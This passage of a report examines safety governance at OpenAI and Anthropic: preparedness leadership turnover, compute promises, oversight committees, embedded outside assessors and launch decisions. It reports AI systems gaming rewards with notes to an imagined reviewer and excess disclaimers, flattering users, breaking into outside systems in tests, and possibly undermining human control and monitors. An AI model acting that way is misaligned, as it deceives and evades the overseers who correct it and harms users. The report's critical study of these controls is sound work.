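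By the time of the advertisement, OpenAI was facing several wrongful death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions, and some claimed that conversations with it were linked to suicides. The *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had disclosed that more than a million people a week discussed severe mental distress with the chatbot. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, and some of those people may have found the conversations helpful.

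This kind of harm fits badly into a framework built around catastrophes because it happens to one person at a time, but the total could still be very large. If 100 million people used a model and it led to one additional death for every 50,000 of them, 2,000 people would die. That falls within what OpenAI calls severe harm, but no capability test would have flagged the model, because none of the tracked categories covers the danger. The deaths also would not meet the standard in OpenAI's compliance document, which counts deaths from a single incident.

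OpenAI has set up an eight-person council to advise on users' wellbeing, improved ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations and made crisis hotlines easier to reach. It has also admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI may well test for such failures before a release, but its Preparedness Framework does not require it to hold a model back because of them. A specialist who thought a new model was dangerous for people in a mental health crisis would be in much the same position as the ethics team with the biased hiring tool.

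One answer would be to widen the framework to cover mental health, bias and other social harms, but the preparedness team might then have too many subjects and too few clear thresholds, which was part of why ethics work was so easy to put off. Another answer would be to keep the preparedness role narrow and give someone else the right to delay a release over harm to users' mental health. That person would need an agreed test, such as how often a model encourages a delusion during a long conversation, and the company would have to set a limit before testing the model.

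## Who appoints, moves and funds the people in these roles

A company could give its head of preparedness a written right to hold back any model, which the chief executive cannot overrule. But if the head blocked a launch, the chief executive could still move them to another job and appoint someone who reads the same evidence more favourably. The new head could then approve the launch without anyone breaking a rule.

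A dismissal like that would at least attract attention. Quieter methods work before anyone refuses anything. A chief executive can appoint someone who seldom objects. The head's manager can set other priorities, or hint before a pay review that another delay would be unwelcome. A team without enough computing power for thorough tests may be able to report only a suspicion, which is easy to dismiss. Whoever controls appointment, the reporting line, the budget and removal can therefore make a written right nearly useless without rewriting it.

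Companies need these controls, because they must be able to replace a head of preparedness who does the job badly, and someone has to divide up the computing power. The danger is greatest when the person who wants the launch holds all these controls. Anthropic has reduced this danger somewhat by choosing co-founders, who are hard to push aside, as its Responsible Scaling Officers. OpenAI has filled its preparedness post with employees, none of whom held it for a year.

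### Three heads in under three years

| Head of Preparedness | In post | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | About 9 months | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | About 8 months | He joined a healthcare team |
| No known head | About March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 to 11 months | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
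| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | About 5 months | He moved to work on self-improving AI |

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, is the fullest account of the first two heads of OpenAI's preparedness team. It gives the team's start as December 2023, two months after OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI removed Madry from the post without a public announcement. Days later, US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because the letter came after the move. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, Madry's influence was personal and did not come with the post, so his successor would have had to build it up again.

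Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" three weeks earlier. He described the move as his own choice, saying he wanted to write code again after 11 years. He had helped prepare version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published the day after his announcement, but he left the post before it took effect.

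OpenAI did not replace him at once. A spokesperson said the company had put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had chaired for two months, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The post stayed empty until February 2026, when Altman announced on social media that he had recruited Scandinaro, who "has his work cut out for him" (*OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

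OpenAI therefore had no known head of preparedness for about a third of the time between the team's announcement and the end of July 2026.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI moved any of the three for objecting to a launch. Turnover is also high in the rest of the company. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to TNW, and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, announced her departure after eight months in the job. The short tenures may reflect OpenAI's general turnover more than its attitude to safety. But they weaken the role whatever the reason, because after seven months a head has seen few major launches and had little time to earn the trust of the people who run them.

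### Heidecke, Jain and the July reorganisation

News reports about OpenAI's safety leaders are confusing because they use "head of safety" for different posts. The main example is Johannes Heidecke, who is given that title in a headline by Chen (2026), *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He was head of safety systems, as Axios and Stan both write, and ran the department in which OpenAI placed the Head of Preparedness. His work included preparedness evaluations, but he did not hold the preparedness post.

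Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. Wired reported that when OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became Vice-President of Research and Safety. Glaese presumably reports to Chen, since Stan describes the new structure as reporting to a research lead.

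The Engadget article suggests that Glaese's post replaced Heidecke's, but Stan says Heidecke's post remained, under Glaese's, and that Saachi Jain filled it temporarily while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", which supports Stan's account. OpenAI may have made her appointment permanent by then, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title.

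OpenAI's September guidelines would give the head of safety a veto over training runs. If that person is Jain, the new reporting line means she would be stopping research while working for Glaese, the executive responsible for research. Glaese could not cancel the veto under the guidelines as news reports describe them, but she could influence Jain's pay, priorities and prospects. That influence could make Jain hesitate to use the veto even if Glaese never mentioned it.

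There is a reasonable case for making Glaese responsible for both research and safety. She can slow a project without first persuading another department, and she may hear of problems sooner than a safety executive outside research would. The benefit depends on how OpenAI judges her performance. If it rewards her mainly for better models, having "safety" in her title will not change much.

The change may also be smaller than it looks. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, so Heidecke's department had not been independent for long before Glaese's appointment.

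### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

Several outlets, including Engadget, repeated the *Financial Times* report of August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) attributed the change to a restructuring. These outlets relied on the *Financial Times*, so their articles do not make the claim any more certain. TNW later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

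OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn it when TNW added the denial to its article.

OpenAI divided the work by subject, which neither side disputes, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The company says the leaders report to Jain, and nobody seems to have contested this.

The *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagree about whether these people still form a team, which could mean, for example, that they share a budget, that a manager sits between the specialists and Jain, or that they must produce a joint assessment. OpenAI mentioned none of these in its statement, nor did it name a Head of Preparedness, although naming one would have been the easiest way to refute the report. The *Financial Times* seems closer to the truth about the structure. OpenAI is right that the work continues, and it designated Astra as its first Critical model only a month later.

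As of early December 2026, nobody appears to hold the title of Head of Preparedness at OpenAI, and no news outlet seems to have reported a successor to Scandinaro. The lack of reports is not conclusive, because OpenAI did not publicly announce Madry's move, and outsiders learned of Candela's departure weeks afterwards. But the company publicised the vacancy widely in December 2025 and Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment himself, so an unannounced appointment now would differ from how OpenAI handled the last one.

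Agarwal has also left OpenAI. In August, Axios listed her among the company's recent departures but did not say whether she still chaired the Safety Advisory Group when she left. The framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public who chairs the group.

### One team or several

OpenAI's argument for putting safety specialists among the people who build models predates the 2026 reorganisation. In May 2024 Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The argument has become stronger since, because some of the danger now arises during research and internal use, and someone who first sees a model shortly before launch is too late to reduce that danger.

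The subjects also require different knowledge. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen may know little about software exploits. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved specialists into the teams that build the systems and regarded this as an improvement.

Critics worry about dangers that span more than one subject. A model might fall slightly short of the Critical threshold in both cybersecurity and self-improvement, and each leader could correctly report that it had not crossed the threshold. But a model that can both break into computers and improve its own abilities might be more dangerous than either report suggests, and neither leader is responsible for saying so. Jain could combine the findings, but she has a whole department to run. The Safety Advisory Group could too, but it depends on the reports that staff send it.

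A related problem is finding risks that fit no existing category, which the 2023 framework required the Preparedness team to do. A leader responsible for biology has strong reason to look for new biological risks, but much less reason to look for a kind of harm that no leader is responsible for.

OpenAI started with a central preparedness team, spread the work across several teams by April 2025, advertised for a single head eight months later, and divided the work again about five months after that person arrived. The advertisement suggests that OpenAI found something missing when nobody was in overall charge. The return to divided work suggests that a single head did not fully solve the problem, or that other priorities intervened. The company was preparing for a stock market listing, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

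Neither arrangement lasted long enough for a fair comparison. OpenAI could leave the specialists with the engineers and still address the critics' main concern by making one person responsible for a combined assessment of each model. That would also help with accountability, since people inside and outside the company would know whom to ask if the assessment turned out to be wrong.

### The 20% that Superalignment never received

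OpenAI made its best-known promise of resources for safety to a different team, Superalignment, which it created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The team did research and did not assess models for release. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the computing power used to train and run models).

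About six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could request more capacity between reviews. Senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

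The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% at first with most of it in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have refused requests for three years without technically breaking the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

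The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company acquired more, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total, even if OpenAI had delivered all of it.

The team also depended on Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, who led it with Jan Leike. In November 2023 Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Five sources said the shortage then grew worse, while another said it had existed from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

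All the sources except Leike were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. The shortage limited the team's research but didn't stop it, since the team published one paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

### What safety work gets now

OpenAI does not seem to publish how much of its computing power, money or staff goes to preparedness. The best recent figure, which Constantin also reported, is that monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. The Superalignment promise used the same percentage, but this computing power goes to monitoring models at work, and safety staff cannot use any of it for research of their choice.

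One advantage over the old promise is that the resources used for monitoring grow with the work OpenAI monitors, so nobody has to ask for more each time a model gets bigger. OpenAI's leadership could still reduce the monitoring, but engineers would have to change a running system, which is harder to hide than refusing a request.

Other safety work probably still has to compete for resources. When Scandinaro joined, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East cited people familiar with OpenAI who said that researchers increasingly had to compete for computing credits and executive approval as the company concentrated on ChatGPT. Mark Chen disputed that long-term research was suffering and said that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power. The complaints came mainly from researchers in general and from teams building image and video generators, so they are only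 indirect evidence about safety work. Chen's answer is also inconclusive, because foundational research can include work that makes models more capable as well as safer.

### Launch pace and David Robinson's resignation

Safety staff also need enough time to do their testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was unfair and that the company's practices remained rigorous.

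David Robinson made a broader complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that the consequences of its failures were growing with its models' abilities, as summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had led OpenAI's work on transparency about safety and was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

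Robinson described his former colleagues as clever people who worked hard and tried to make good choices. But he objected that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and so falls short of the care he thinks is necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

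David Robinson also thinks new rules would not be enough. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). If he is right, giving a head of preparedness a veto would help less than its supporters expect. Someone who thought a model needed another month of testing would still have to say so to colleagues already preparing the next launch.

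Josh Marshall notes in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson is not a programmer or data scientist. Robinson's team explained the models to outsiders, so he is a better witness to deadlines than to how dangerous the models are. Marshall found him fairly credible because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic about both AI enthusiasm and AI doom, but suspected that he had absorbed some of the company's assumptions in his years there. The published summaries of Robinson's essay do not include a case in which OpenAI overruled a particular safety objection.

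OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures may well make its models safer, but none gives staff more time before a launch. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That promise does address Robinson's complaint about pace, because keeping it would sometimes mean delaying a model. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved a version of Astra that had failed its safety tests.

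## What boards and outside assessors add

Suppose OpenAI's head of preparedness tells the chief executive that a model's safeguards are too weak, and the chief executive decides to release it anyway. If nobody else has seen the evidence, the head can only resign or go to the press, and both have serious personal consequences. But if the board received the same report on the same day, the chief executive has to expect questions from people who can reverse the decision. The launch may still go ahead, but the chief executive will have to give the board a better reason than keeping to the schedule.

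The head gains no new right in this example but becomes harder to overrule. The report also gives the head some protection, because if the chief executive moves the head to another job a month after the launch, directors who read the warning can ask whether the move was a punishment.

For board oversight to work, directors need the evidence before the release, preferably from someone other than the executive who wants to launch. Some of them must be able to understand it, and they have to act on any warning it contains.

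### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to advise the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". Obsolete reported that the first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five employees, among them Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The committee could hardly be an independent check on Altman while he sat on it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it and that Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI declined to comment on why Altman had left.

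The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two states allowed OpenAI to form a public benefit corporation, which can raise money more easily, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes Kolter's oversight as a key part of the agreements. OpenAI promised that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the corporation's board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

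According to O'Brien, the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter described this power more mildly, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The two descriptions are compatible if the committee usually requests a delay first and orders a halt only as a last resort. Kolter also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements probably mainly make those powers harder to remove, since OpenAI would have to answer to two state officials if it weakened the committee.

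The committee also considers risks outside the Preparedness Framework. Kolter said its concerns included chatbots' effects on people's mental health, so it could delay a model that endangered vulnerable users even if the model had crossed no capability threshold.

There seems to be no public case of the committee reversing or delaying a decision. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow its training in August 2026, so the committee may have been involved. The public record would look the same whether the committee privately requested changes weeks before a launch or approved everything.

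The committee's resources are also unclear. In November 2025 it had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Kolter was also running Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Without staff, its members depend on the company to identify risks for them.

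### Paul Christiano's reasons for joining

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He is unusually pessimistic for someone joining a company's oversight committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs not based on a precise model.

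His argument has two parts. First, he thinks AI systems may be able to do all of AI research within several months to several years, and each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. The six months after that point, he thinks, might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. Second, companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He believes recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

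Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the committee to give it expertise and because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He says his decision is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

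His appointment makes it harder for executives to get a weak technical argument past the committee. But he cannot halt a release alone unless each member has a veto, and nothing public suggests that they do. In his statement, he says the committee oversees risk management but does not mention its power to halt a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to give people with no financial interest in the company some control over it. The trust started with five trustees, including Christiano. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and elect their successors.

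The trust's main power is to select and remove directors. Anthropic planned for it to choose a majority of the board within four years, but by 2024 it had appointed only one director and was down to three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI. It now generally chooses the board's majority.

Choosing directors gives the trust indirect influence over a release. In 2024 Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, pointed out that directors selected by the trust still owe duties to the stockholders. They can also weigh the public interest, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but they may hesitate to block a profitable model. The trust could replace directors who ignored a serious danger, but that would be a drastic response to a single launch and probably too slow to stop it.

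Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trust also receives each Risk Report with the internal criticism and must approve some of the reports. Anthropic's specialists therefore know that their written objections will reach people above the chief executive, even if the Responsible Scaling Officer disagrees with them. But the objections usually arrive after the decision, and the trustees would have to persuade the board to reverse it. There seems to be no public case of the trust withholding its approval or using its power to trigger an outside review.

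### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Directors can also learn about a model from people outside the company. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how the company operates, including whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model.

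In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.
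- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend.
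- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than oversight. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

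Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and documents from safety cases. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

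Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses internally. The second restriction is serious because some of the most worrying behaviour happens before release. Transluce can still tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding just for being unfavourable.

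In its general principles for assessors, published in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it mostly benefits OpenAI when the finding is that the company is releasing models too quickly.

The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because the committee will see evidence that has not been edited by OpenAI's managers, although those managers chose what Transluce could examine. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if talks with OpenAI's staff and executives fail. OpenAI's published framework does not give its own Head of Preparedness a way to take disputes directly to the committee.

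Critics object mainly to the limits on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

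These rules would discourage an employee from reporting that a manager had ignored a warning. A casual remark at lunch is weak evidence for a public report, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, but it could do so by controlling what assessors publish, without knowing whom they talk to.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it intends to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment. None of the published terms lets an assessor delay a release or a training run.

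### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of what outside assessors can achieve, because some of it is finished. An early review had a visible effect. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of how Anthropic's February Risk Report dealt with the automation of AI research. METR had found the report's conclusion inadequately supported, and in an updated review it anticipated changes to the public report.

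In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another section, from Anthropic's August report, on the danger that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

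Their reason for agreeing should worry Anthropic more than reassure it. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion becomes less reliable with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that the public version left out, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

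METR's access then improved considerably. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Better access let METR learn more, but it could publish less of what it learned. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable when the subject is how to speed up AI research, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement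 instead of Anthropic's.

The evidence concerned how much AI speeds up AI progress, and a doubling is part of Anthropic's standard for a "highly capable" model. In its public Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

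Outside assessors can also help before they write anything. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff who were gathering material for METR later found transcripts this search had missed, including a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

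### How independent are the assessors?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR's roughly 35 employees are too few to check a company with thousands, and that METR is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It accepts free use of the companies' models but takes no cash from them for its work.

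Because companies can revoke access, an assessor that expects to need permission again next year has a reason to soften its criticism now. METR's size is less of a concern, since it is not trying to supervise everything Anthropic does and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Its criticism of Anthropic's August report suggests that its social ties have not silenced it, though outsiders cannot tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher.

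A more independent organisation would still find assessment technically difficult. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or reject. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that others have written and tested, but METR and Apollo often have to devise the test and interpret the result themselves. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence to judge whether the assessors were right.

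### Knowledge and power compared

| Body | Information | People | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Safety information that reaches the corporation's board; Transluce's full findings | Four directors in late 2025; Christiano joined in 2026 | Can act before a launch | Halt a release |
| Anthropic's LTBT | Risk Reports, internal criticism and the resulting decisions | Five trustees at its founding | Usually learns of a decision afterwards | Choose and remove directors; withhold approval in marginal risk cases |
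| Assessors at OpenAI | Models, data and staff that OpenAI approves | Six from Apollo; numbers for the others not announced | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | None over releases; can publish within limits |
| METR at Anthropic | Almost the same systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Six | Published two reviews about 14 and 16 weeks after mid-July | None over releases; can publish, with redactions |

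The SSC has the most power over a launch, but its members are directors, and at least the chair has another demanding job. METR's team at Anthropic probably knows more about the models it studies than any director does, but it cannot stop their release. Boards and outside assessors are more useful together, so Transluce's direct access to the SSC matters more than its right to publish.

The main obstacle is that outside assessments are slow. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report covered models from mid-July and appeared in late October and early November, too late to affect the original decisions about those models. Apollo's four months at OpenAI could easily include several launches. The SSC could ask the assessors for provisional findings before each launch, and the published terms don't seem to prevent this.

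## What happened when safety concerns met release plans

There seems to be no public case of a safety officer at an AI company stopping a release that the chief executive wanted. Companies have delayed, restricted and cancelled models over safety concerns, mostly in 2026, but as far as outsiders can tell, their leaders agreed with those decisions. In the known cases where staff had doubts that the leadership did not share, the company went ahead with the launch.

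### Three OpenAI launches in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the Preparedness team had squeezed its tests into about a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the tests took nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. According to the *Journal*'s sources, an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

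Most of this account comes from anonymous employees. OpenAI told the *Post* it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its published assessment rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, which was low enough for release. It is unclear whether anyone formally asked for a delay. The leaders may never have had to overrule an objection, because the launch date left the team little time to find grounds for one.

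Time was again the problem in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests and given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, defended the pace, saying automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The complaints came from unnamed people who knew the testing process. Giving Heidecke a veto would not have helped them, because he did not share their objection.

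Later that month, on 25 April, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. The company's tests and its trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after the launch, and soon afterwards said in a published account that launching it had been the wrong decision.

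This is the best-documented case of a launch despite internal doubts, because OpenAI described it itself. It is a poor guide to how the company would treat a warning about a catastrophe, because the testers were not assessing severe risks and their doubts rested on an impression, while the figures were favourable. OpenAI promised afterwards to let such problems block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely, but it did not say who would have the authority to block one.

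### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required those safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who explained the danger in an interview with *Time*.

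The officer's view influenced the decision here, or at least matched it. Anthropic could have used the ambiguous evidence to justify lighter safeguards, but it chose stricter ones, which meant extra work and some wrongly blocked questions. There is no sign, though, that any leader opposed the stricter choice, and it does not seem to have delayed the model's release. An officer can get burdensome safeguards approved more easily than a cancelled launch, because with safeguards the company can still sell the product.

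### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026 by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release and limiting it to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, according to News Trends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*. The model was much more capable than its predecessors and had behaved worryingly in some internal tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before staff could use it more widely as an agent. That review is one of the few known checks on a model's use inside a company, though 24 hours is a short time for it.

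Anthropic had already interrupted the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff noticed in February that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had taught them.

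In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. Teams were producing environments faster than the company could check them. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it reinstated them only after repairs.

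In the same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work. Few published cases show a protective team with this much influence over a company's resources. The company's leadership presumably approved, because a security team could hardly reassign 150 engineers on its own.

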